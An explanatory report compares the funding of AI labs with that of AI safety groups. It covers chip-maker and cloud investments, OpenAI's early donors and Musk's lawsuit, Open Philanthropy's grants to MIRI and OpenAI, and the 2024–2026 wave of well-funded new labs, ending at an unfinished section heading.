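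Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that misjudging growth in demand by one year could bankrupt a company that buys computing far ahead. Suppliers would probably be much less willing to sign such contracts with a company without reserves. Much of the money labs raise therefore serves as a reserve to back their contracts for future computing.

### Why chip makers invest in their customers

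Nvidia, which makes most of the specialised chips used in AI, also buys shares in labs that need them. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Nvidia joined the $200 million seed round of Mirendil, a San Francisco lab. Nvidia also invested in the $110 million round of Noeri, a lab started by two Stanford professors, and has a stake in Safe Superintelligence. Google, which designs its own AI chips, invested in Mirendil's $1 billion round in November 2026.

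Such an investment can be cheaper than it looks. Suppose a chip maker pays $100 million for shares in a lab, and the lab spends $60 million of that on chips that cost $20 million to make. The chip maker earns $40 million on the sale, so the shares cost it a net $60 million. An ordinary venture fund would pay the full $100 million for the same shares.

The chip maker saves money only if its investment leads to extra sales. If the lab would have bought the same chips with someone else's money, or if another customer was waiting for them, the chip maker gains nothing on the sale. It may still want more independent labs to exist, because otherwise it would depend on a few huge customers, some of which design their own chips.

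Cloud companies have similar reasons, and their deals with Anthropic are much larger. Google has invested about $23 billion in the company and promised another $20 billion if Anthropic meets performance targets. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, or about $5 for every dollar Google has invested so far. Amazon has invested $18 billion, and Anthropic has guaranteed it $110 billion of purchases, or about $6 for every dollar. Anthropic would have needed to buy computing from somebody anyway, so the investments didn't produce all of this spending.

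Broadcom, another chip maker, backs debt that finances chips for its customer Anthropic. In two deals worth $35 billion and $63 billion, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom covers most of the debt in the first deal. Critics call arrangements in which suppliers finance their own customer "circular deals". These arrangements concentrate risk, because if demand for AI fell sharply, a supplier could lose its sales and the value of its shares at the same time.

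Safety groups get almost none of this money because a chip maker that gave $100 million to a policy institute could not expect chip sales in return.

### Is safety work short of money or of people?

Safety groups may also raise less because they ask for less. A research group that grows from 15 people to 30 needs someone to choose new projects, supervise inexperienced researchers and handle practical matters such as payroll and office space. Few people in such a young field have done this before, and an extra $10 million will not give anyone that experience by next year.

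Some people close to the field think money is now plentiful. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in September 2026 that "the billionaires have most of the obvious things covered". His exceptions were some partisan organisations and especially political candidates, who cannot accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors. The funder Coefficient Giving probably isn't short of money either, since it appealed in the same post for people to start new safety organisations. Its programme, Project Tailwind, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for teams that have a strong track record.

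Others have seen good groups ask for more than funders could give. Mowshowitz, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants three times, struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021. By 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 there were even more, many of which were "growing beyond our ability to support them". This is evidence that one fund was short of money, though good applicants may still have received some.

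Mowshowitz also found that he couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. A good group could therefore go unfunded because the people judging applications have too little time, even if money were available.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Alexander was writing about the obvious opportunities, and Mowshowitz agrees that the best of those whose merits outsiders can easily see are probably getting funded. He is more concerned about good work that large donors find hard to understand or to fit into their programmes. He was also describing 2025, and funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026. Neither writer counted the projects that failed for lack of money, so these are informed impressions, and the increase in grants will be a better test. If funders struggle to spend it well, the shortage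 of people was limiting safety work more than the shortage of money.

Safety groups are short of people partly because they are short of money. The heads of the largest technology companies have offered individual AI experts more than $300 million, according to Mint, and a nonprofit has no shares to offer. It could pay higher salaries, but some of the extra money would go to people who would have done the work for less.

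Recruiting from outside the field may be a better solution. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, is starting a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Astral Codex Ten reports that it aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and grow to 30 to 100 for that September. If it succeeds, it will show that the supply of researchers can grow quickly, although the institute would still need people to manage them.

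Labs are short of people too, yet investors fund them. Flapping Airplanes had 11 employees when it raised $180 million, or about $16 million per employee. Thinking Machines Lab lost three of its founders to OpenAI and Meta within a few months and still sought new money at a possible valuation of $50 billion. A lab can spend heavily on computing without hiring anyone, while a policy group has little to spend money on besides staff. A shortage of people therefore limits safety groups more than labs, but it can't explain why investors give so much to labs with so few staff.

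### What happens when safety has a paying customer?

If safety groups raise less money mainly because they can't charge the people who benefit from their work, investors should be more interested in safety companies that can. Companies that sell safety work are therefore a useful test of this explanation.

Goodfire's experience fits this prediction. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, and sells tools that help developers find and correct faults in their models. It raised $7 million in August 2024. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* reports that it raised another $50 million in April 2025, and Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The total of $207 million, raised in a year and a half, is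 several times the sums reported for Redwood Research or FAR.AI.

Public fame probably does not explain Goodfire's success. Its chief executive had previously started a recruitment company, and its chief scientist had founded DeepMind's team for the same kind of research. These are excellent credentials, but they do not make someone widely known. Some investors may also have cared about safety for its own sake. Anthropic joined the 2025 round, and Amodei called this branch of interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable and steerable. Eric Schmidt, whose foundation gives grants for trustworthy AI, bought shares in 2026.

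Irregular, an Israeli company that tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks or fall victim to them, has followed a similar path. Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million and already had millions of dollars in annual revenue. In *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models*, Brandom (2025) cited an unnamed source who put its valuation at $450 million. A year later, the company was seeking money at a $1.5 billion valuation but had not yet completed the deal, according to Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026). HiddenLayer, which protects companies' AI systems from attack while they are running, raised $100 million in September 2026, according to Arghire (2026) in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*.

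Investors do seem to fund safety work once it has paying customers. But these are successful companies, and those that fail to raise money rarely announce it, so the examples don't show how often safety startups raise this much.

Even successful AI safety companies raise much less than the best-funded labs. Goodfire's largest round was less than a sixth of Mirendil's. One likely reason is that safety companies have a smaller market. The research firm Gartner expects sales of products that secure AI to reach nearly $4.8 billion in 2027, according to The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A*. Anthropic alone took in $11.6 billion in one quarter of 2026. An investor who believes Gartner's forecast can expect a good safety company to become valuable, but can't easily imagine it being worth a trillion dollars.

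Customers also pay mainly for protection that benefits them. A bank will buy software that stops an attacker from taking over its AI agent, and a lab will pay to find a fault before its users do. Neither has much reason to pay for research on dangers that mostly affect other people, or for a study that might persuade a government to delay its product.

Selling to labs can also compromise independence. Irregular's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Globes describes it as being at the centre of hacking allegations against those same companies. An evaluator in that position may be honest, but it could lose much of its income by publishing something its customers dislike.

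Even without customers, safety groups can occasionally raise as much as some AI labs. Coefficient Giving alone gave Resolution $160 million, slightly more than Goodfire's largest funding round. But six grants of that size would use up nearly all that Coefficient is expected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

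## How did famous backers affect the funding of OpenAI and its contemporaries?

Around 2010, the people who wanted to build very capable AI and the people who feared it went to the same conferences and asked some of the same rich men for money. Well-known backers helped both groups. They probably gave OpenAI a faster start, mainly by helping it recruit, but their support can't explain the billions that came later, which investors provided only once OpenAI could offer them a share of its profits.

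### DeepMind and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that wrote about the dangers of advanced AI and co-hosted the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and turned to technical research. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook.

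Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the summit in 2010, the year they started DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman. They used the trip to meet Thiel, whose venture firm then invested a little over $2 million in the company. Tallinn and Elon Musk bought shares too. Musk has said he did so to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports.

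Thiel and Tallinn backed both DeepMind, a lab, and MIRI, a safety group, with very different results. MIRI took in only $1.6 million in 2015, according to Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which suggests that a famous backer is not enough to attract large sums. DeepMind had shares to sell and could show a buyer working software that had taught itself to play Atari games, while MIRI had theoretical papers that few people were qualified to judge.

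A famous donor could also help safety research directly. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute invited researchers to apply for grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says that $6 million was available, and that with only that amount the institute would have had to turn down a number of promising proposals. Open Philanthropy, then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added about $1.2 million. At least in one funder's judgement, the field already had more good proposals than money in 2015, and the call for proposals that Musk's donation funded had revealed them.

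### The $1 billion pledge

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Altman ran Y Combinator, a well-known investor in startups, and Sutskever was a leading researcher at Google. The founders announced that their backers, including Thiel and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had committed $1 billion.

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI (2024), but Musk replied that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In the same email, which Fortune (2024) quotes at greater length, he proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment, insisted that it was real and added, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." He also asked for an announcement that would appeal more to the general public, with a longer version for possible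 recruits. OpenAI released the emails to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had reason to choose ones that embarrassed him, but they do show that he picked the figure at least partly for the impression it would make.

By OpenAI's figures, the nonprofit received roughly $135 million, about 14% of what its backers had pledged. Musk gave less than $45 million of that, under a third, and other donors gave more than $90 million.

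The shortfall doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because OpenAI said at launch that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion in the next few years, and it later replaced most donations with investment. But a researcher choosing an employer in 2015, or a donor choosing between OpenAI and MIRI, would have seen the $1 billion figure.

OpenAI hasn't said exactly when it received the $135 million, but spread evenly over five years, it would come to $27 million a year, about 17 times MIRI's income in 2015. The pledge made OpenAI look more than 600 times as rich as MIRI.

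### What the trial added

In a lawsuit filed in 2024, Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity by adding a for-profit arm. He had claimed on X in 2023 that he had donated $100 million to OpenAI, but when the case came to trial in the spring of 2026, he testified that he had given $38 million "in strict monetary terms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026). That is about four times what he gave the Future of Life Institute, so he favoured the lab over safety grants far less heavily than investors and donors as a whole do today.

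Musk argued that he had given OpenAI his ideas and reputation as well as money. "Without me, it would not exist," he told the court. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* reports his testimony that he had recruited Sutskever even though Google's founders repeatedly tried to keep him, and that OpenAI had relied on his connections with the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia for computing power. He claimed that he was the only one whose calls Microsoft's Satya Nadella would answer.

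The most direct evidence about what a famous backer did for OpenAI comes from Elon Musk himself, in a case where he stood to gain by exaggerating his role. He claimed to have provided "all of the initial funding". That may be true of the first few months, but others eventually gave at least twice as much as he did. His account of recruiting Sutskever is more specific and easier to believe. Even so, a less famous person with the same contacts could have phoned Nadella.

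On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had misused his donations. Musk promised to appeal. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal under way that summer, but that appeal is in a separate case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets.

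### One funder judges both

Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI and OpenAI within months of each other and published long explanations of its decisions. These decisions are the closest thing to a controlled comparison between a safety group and a lab with famous founders.

Open Philanthropy looked at MIRI first. MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all from its "agent foundations" programme, which used mathematics to study how a highly reliable AI system should reason. Open Philanthropy divided four of them among its four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers, seven of whom were computer science professors. Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme and why it might matter.

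The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work difficult but unimpressive, although one paper did much better. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also thought the work especially unlikely to help if very powerful AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's models. MIRI had predicted that, without much more time to discuss the work, reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Anyone who accepted that prediction couldn't tell from the bad reviews alone whether it had.

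Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It decided instead on a single grant of $500,000, which Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates to August 2016. MIRI (2016) said this was the largest grant it had ever received.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. It credited MIRI with explaining the problem of giving machines goals that match human values early and in detail. It also thought its own assessment might be wrong, expected MIRI to draw more researchers into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time the review had taken. It could have justified any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the one that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". It evidently knew that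 other donors would judge MIRI by the size of the grant.

Seven months later, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said most of the benefit would come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with another director. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this much broader proposal.

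Open Philanthropy was betting on OpenAI's future importance. It thought that if AI that could transform society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to be "an extraordinarily important organization", with far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that employed top researchers and was advancing the technology, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description well. It had visited OpenAI's office, spoken to its leaders and consulted other organisations and its own advisers, but its account mentions no review of individual papers like the one MIRI went through.

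Open Philanthropy therefore judged MIRI on the quality of its research and OpenAI on whether it would become important. A lab can meet the second standard without having done any useful safety work, but a safety group that doesn't build AI systems can hardly meet it at all.

Personal ties complicate the comparison. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and Christiano were also two of the four advisers on the MIRI review. These ties may have led Open Philanthropy to view OpenAI more favourably. However, Christiano tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI's work, which would be surprising if he were steering money away from it. MIRI also had friends at Open Philanthropy, as the two organisations had talked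 informally for years and both had roots in effective altruism. If personal ties did help OpenAI, they helped through private contact rather than fame, because neither Amodei nor Christiano was famous outside the field in 2017.

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money and described the deal as "mutual validation". The grant was small compared with the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, but if Open Philanthropy paid it in full, it made up more than a fifth of everything the nonprofit received. The endorsement may have been valuable too, but OpenAI needed the money much more than the pledge suggested.

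In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was one very positive review by a machine learning researcher of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. An earlier review had covered an early version of this result, but no outside expert had assessed it because MIRI hadn't written it up yet.

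This is good evidence that a safety group could raise more money by producing better work, but reputation mattered too. Open Philanthropy gave the review so much weight partly because the machine learning community regarded the reviewer as outstanding, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as excited about MIRI. It remained sceptical of the research overall, but it worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI because it had by then made several more grants in the field. It later followed a committee's advice and granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years.

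### How much could MIRI have used?

MIRI couldn't have spent $30 million quickly. Its director, Nate Soares, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending time on fundraising if MIRI had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers and operations staff. Any further money would go to prizes for solving open problems in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million.

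MIRI was already spending about $2 million a year and had about $2.5 million in reserve. If its other donors had kept up that budget, granting every one of these wishes for three years would have cost roughly $11 million to $17 million:

- $3 million to $6 million for the larger budget
- $3.5 million to $5.5 million to fill the reserves
- $5 million for the prizes

MIRI's limited ability to use more money explains only about half of the difference between its first grant and OpenAI's. MIRI could have used several million dollars, but it got $500,000 because Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of MIRI's research.

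### Did fame make the difference?

Open Philanthropy's explanation of the OpenAI grant never mentions Musk or Altman. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 to the Oxford institute in the same month as OpenAI's $30 million, or about a fifteenth as much. The institute's director, Nick Bostrom, was a famous safety researcher who had written *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI that Musk had recommended. The gap between the two grants suggests that Open Philanthropy was not simply paying for famous names.

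Fame could still have helped OpenAI raise money indirectly, by attracting researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to top AI researchers, and Musk had helped OpenAI hire at least one of them. Such researchers were expensive, and OpenAI's 2016 tax filing shows that it paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million, more than MIRI's entire income in 2015. Musk's name, the headline figure of $1 billion and the chance to work with Sutskever probably all made later hires easier, though it is impossible to know how many of OpenAI's early staff would have joined without Musk. MIRI was older and also had a famous backer, Thiel, but it did theoretical work outside mainstream academia and had very little hands-on experience of machine learning.

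Musk's departure is a rough test of how much OpenAI depended on him. In early 2017, its leaders began to calculate how much computing they would need and concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year. According to OpenAI, that was far more than any of them, "especially Elon", thought a nonprofit could raise. OpenAI had raised about $135 million in donations by bringing together several of the best-known people in technology, a huge sum for a charity of that kind but a small fraction of what its leaders now wanted. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the founders considered many ways of raising more, including cryptocurrency.

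According to OpenAI, everyone, including Musk, agreed to create a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to hold a majority of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive. He withheld his donations during the negotiations, and Hoffman covered salaries and operating costs. Musk left in February 2018. That December he emailed that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

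In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm with a cap on what investors could earn. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. This was more than OpenAI had raised from all its donors, and it came a year after the company lost Musk, its most famous backer. Musk may deserve some credit, since he had helped hire the researchers and introduced OpenAI to Microsoft. But Microsoft was also getting a share of the profits and a large customer for its cloud, neither of which the nonprofit's donors had received.

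### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and started Anthropic in 2021. They were much less famous than Musk or Altman, but Dario had led research at OpenAI, including the work on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in May 2021, joined by Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt. The round raised $124 million, nearly as much as OpenAI's nonprofit had ever received in donations.

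Some of the main donors to AI safety were among the first to buy shares in Anthropic. They shared the founders' worries about AI and knew the founders or knew people who did. The founders' track record and contacts explain these early investments better than fame does. Unlike OpenAI's early donors, these investors also stood to make a profit.

Anthropic's second round was much larger, raising $580 million in April 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a celebrated crypto billionaire who had promised to give away most of his fortune, led the round. His name doesn't seem to have attracted much money from other investors, because about $500 million came from his own companies.

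When Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, Anthropic kept the money it had already received from his investment. The bankruptcy managers took over the shares and later sold them for more than $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation had also promised grants to AI safety groups, and its staff resigned, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of them. Some groups that had already received their grants feared that the bankruptcy court would make them return the money.

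## What are investors paying for when they fund a famous researcher's new lab?

Investors in the new AI labs mostly pay for small groups of people who have already built important AI systems. A famous founder is worth paying for because fame makes such a group easier to assemble. But fame isn't necessary, because a lab led by a little-known doctoral student raised more than $1 billion within a year. Fame alone doesn't set the price either. Ilya Sutskever was already famous before his lab's valuation rose sixfold in about seven months.

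### The wave since 2024

Singh reported in October 2026 that the 29 neolabs in The Economist's count had raised a combined $23 billion. At most ten of them (fewer than 35%) had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often only a research demonstration.

The labs have raised an average of about $790 million each, but a few labs raised much of the money. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised $8 billion, according to The Economist. If the count includes SSI, the other 28 labs raised an average of about $540 million.

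Radical Ventures' *The rise of the neolab* gives higher figures of more than 40 labs and $40 billion over three years. The longer period probably explains some of the difference, but Radical also invests in labs like these, so it has an interest in making the field look lively. The report says venture firms now justify such bets by citing OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier. Each began as a team of researchers with an unproven idea. By Radical's figures, the two companies together raised $5.3 billion before ChatGPT came out. The Economist's 29 neolabs have already raised more than four times as much.

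The table lists the larger rounds and a few smaller ones for comparison. The figures for Periodic Labs, Reflection AI, Humans& and Inception come from Mint, and those for Recursive Superintelligence from The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026).

| Lab | Date | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
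| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million | not reported |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| Inception | November 2025 | $50 million | not reported |
| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.48 billion |
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180 million | $1.5 billion |
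| Adaption Labs | February 2026 | $50 million | not reported |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $4.53 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Spring 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence | May 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion |
| Mirendil | June 2026 | $200 million | not reported |
| Safe Superintelligence | July 2026 | $5 billion (reported) | not reported |
| Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | $1 billion | $6 billion (probable) |
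| Mirendil | November 2026 | $1 billion | not reported |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | not disclosed |

The $6 billion valuation comes from *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026), which describes a lab with no product that had raised $1 billion. This is very probably Flapping Airplanes, since the details fit. The valuations of AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence include the newly raised money, but the others may not, so small differences between the valuations mean little.

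### Safe Superintelligence and its hidden research

Sutskever started SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and the researcher Daniel Levy. Three months later they had raised $1 billion. In February 2025, the company still had no revenue and no product ready to sell (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup*). It soon raised another $2 billion, including $500 million from the venture firm Greenoaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product*.

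Nvidia announced an investment in SSI on 27 July 2026 but didn't disclose the amount. The figure of $5 billion comes from one person briefed on the deal, whom CNA cites without a name. Published totals for SSI disagree mostly because some are older than others. Mint's total of $3 billion, from January 2026, covers the first two rounds, and The Economist's $8 billion adds the Nvidia deal:

$1 billion + $2 billion + $5 billion = $8 billion

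Singh gives the same total but mentions only the first and last of these sums, so the article's figures don't appear to add up. The $8 billion is also only as reliable as the anonymous report about Nvidia.

SSI's investors in 2025 had little research to judge. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reports that even they had received only limited insight into the company's work. Sutskever claimed little himself, telling a podcast that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them. In Radical's view, what mattered was SSI's team, its goal and how much money investors were willing to put in, rather than what it had demonstrated.

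Sutskever's track record was a good reason to listen to him. He helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition program whose success in 2012 led much of the field to adopt deep learning, and he contributed to AlphaGo and OpenAI's GPT models. But he had done all of that before investors valued SSI at $5 billion, so it can't explain why they valued it at $32 billion seven months later, and his fame didn't grow sixfold in that time either. SSI may have made progress that it showed to a few people, or hired researchers who impressed them. Given how little investors reportedly saw, the most likely explanation is that many more of them wanted shares in a lab like this. Fame could still have mattered if they wanted a lab with a famous founder.

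Nvidia's investment is harder to dismiss as a bet on a name. Nvidia (2026) said it had entered the partnership after "rare access into the company's closely guarded research". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also praised Sutskever's record, but if the statement is accurate, Nvidia looked at the research before investing. Nvidia also employs many people who could judge its quality.

Outsiders can't check this, because SSI hasn't published the research. The statement appears in a joint press release, and both companies benefit if people believe the research is impressive. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest. According to The Decoder, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the new deal will increase its computing power about tenfold with Nvidia's systems. Winning a famous customer from Google could have been worth a lot to Nvidia even if the research was only fairly promising.

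### Thinking Machines Lab and the people who left

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Reports in April said she had doubled her fundraising target to $2 billion, at a time when the largest seed round completed so far that year was $200 million. Garfinkle (2025), in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round*, wrote that "we know very little" about what the company was doing.

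Murati raised the full $2 billion in July, before the company had a product. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and other investors included Nvidia, its rival AMD and the trading firm Jane Street. Observer, a New York news site, wrote that her "star power" appeared to be a key reason for investors' confidence. She was better known than most technology executives, having briefly run OpenAI when its board removed Sam Altman in 2023.

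Investors may also have been paying for the team. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was chief scientist, and Barret Zoph, another OpenAI researcher, was chief technology officer. Alec Radford and Bob McGrew, who had also held important jobs at OpenAI, were advisers. An investor who had never heard of Murati might still have wanted to fund that group. But Murati had assembled it, and her contacts and reputation presumably helped.

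Paying for a team is risky because its members can leave. Andrew Tulloch, one of the founders, went to Meta in October 2025. Zoph and another founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Mint reports that the departures rattled investors, who began to question founders more closely about their motives. Dave Munichiello of the venture firm GV wanted to know whether founders would stay for ten years or had "four houses that they need to pay."

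Yet around the same time, Thinking Machines was seeking a $50 billion valuation, four times its seed price. If investors had paid only for the original team, the company should have been asking for less. But it also had a product by then, Tinker, which lets researchers and developers customise AI models. The $50 billion was only an asking price, though, so it doesn't show what investors were willing to pay.

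Nvidia has since announced another "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, again without giving the amount. The lab will use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's systems, which need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. As with SSI, Nvidia can expect the lab to be a large customer whoever works there.

### AMI Labs and a theory investors could examine

Yann LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs gave investors a much clearer idea to assess. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks systems trained mainly on text will never understand the physical world well. AMI wants to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen next in an environment rather than which word comes next in a sentence. For example, a system trained on video might learn that a cup pushed off a table will fall, and use that to plan its actions.

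LeCun had argued for this approach in public for years before he started the company. An investor could read his arguments, ask other experts about them and decide he was wrong, which was hardly possible with SSI. So the approach probably mattered more to AMI's investors than to SSI's.

A focus on world models doesn't explain why LeCun in particular raised the money, since other labs are working on them too. Ámbito's *Neolabs* describes scientific credentials, experience at leading labs and a research record as strong signals for neolab investors, who have no proven solution to assess. LeCun has all three. He also shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on neural networks, and few AI researchers are more famous. Because he has all these advantages, his funding round alone can't show how much each one mattered to investors.

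A distinguished record doesn't always bring in a billion dollars. Sara Hooker had been vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, and before that worked at Google DeepMind. She raised $50 million for Adaption Labs, about a twentieth of AMI's round. Fortune (2026) reports that she wants to make models that need less computing power, so she may have needed less money. But Flapping Airplanes, which has a similar aim, later raised $1 billion.

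### Four Google veterans and 200 friends

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. They plan to automate the research cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, learning from the result and trying again. They want AI systems to run thousands of experiments in parallel, beginning with experiments on AI itself.

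The company announced on 2 December that it had raised $1.2 billion. Dean (2026) reported in *Our Seed Round* that it had 43 people and was already running large-scale experiments. He said that AI agents had worked on improving the company's own models and infrastructure in more than 5,000 automated cycles, and that a few other companies had seen early results. Infobae points out that Dean gave no launch date and named no specific product. He also claimed that each team member was at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knew, but published no data to support this.

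These early results cannot explain why the lead investors chose Discovery Loop. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures had agreed to lead the round by the day the company launched, when it had no office and had not yet hired its team. Jacobs, a co-founder of Radical, wrote that the founders had presented their slides only a few weeks before. He and his colleagues had only the four founders and their plan to judge.

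In explaining their decision, Jacobs and Rosenberg, in *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, wrote much more about the people than the plan. They gave several kinds of reason:

- **Track record:** the founders had helped build Google Search, Google's AI chips, the protein-structure system AlphaFold and the Gemini models.
- **Team:** between them the four understood chips, models and products that reach billions of people.
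- **Approach:** automating experiments could speed up science and engineering, and the company would begin by using its systems for its own research.
- **Fame:** the founders were "legends", and many people considered Dean the greatest software engineer of all time.

An investor's announcement is weak evidence of what persuaded the investor, because it is also an advertisement. Radical had just bought shares whose value depends partly on other people's enthusiasm. Few investors would admit publicly that they had paid for a famous name, and they may not know how much it influenced them. Still, many of the achievements Radical listed are easy to verify and relevant to the plan. Running thousands of experiments at once is largely a problem of managing enormous computer systems, and Dean and Ghemawat spent decades managing such systems at Google.

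The four founders have also worked together for 14 to 30 years. That makes a breakup like the one at Thinking Machines less likely, though still possible when other companies offer hundreds of millions of dollars.

Dean's contacts are among the more than 200 individual investors. They include LeCun, who runs his own lab, and Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with Dean at Google for about a decade and is now one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI. Hinton and LeCun can judge a plan to automate AI research better than most venture capitalists, so their support is some evidence that the plan is sensible. But they may also have wanted to help an old colleague. Their individual stakes aren't public, so they may have risked very little.

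Some of the other investors had reason to return a favour. Dean had invested in 37 AI startups in the two years to July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). One was World Labs, co-founded by Fei-Fei Li, who then invested in Discovery Loop. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reproduces a slide from Dean's pitch that lists AI founders who had come from his Google teams, including founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, SSI and Thinking Machines. The slide was meant to show that Dean can build teams and spot talent, but it also shows that he has very useful contacts among AI founders.

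A founder's fame makes hiring easier, which investors would value even if they didn't care about fame itself. Thousands of people applied to work at Discovery Loop within 24 hours of its launch, and the team held more than 400 in-person interviews before it had an office. An unknown founder with the same plan would have had to search for those people and perhaps pay them more. Fame therefore makes a lab more likely to succeed, even if it is no guide to whether the founder's ideas are right.

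### Similar plans at different prices

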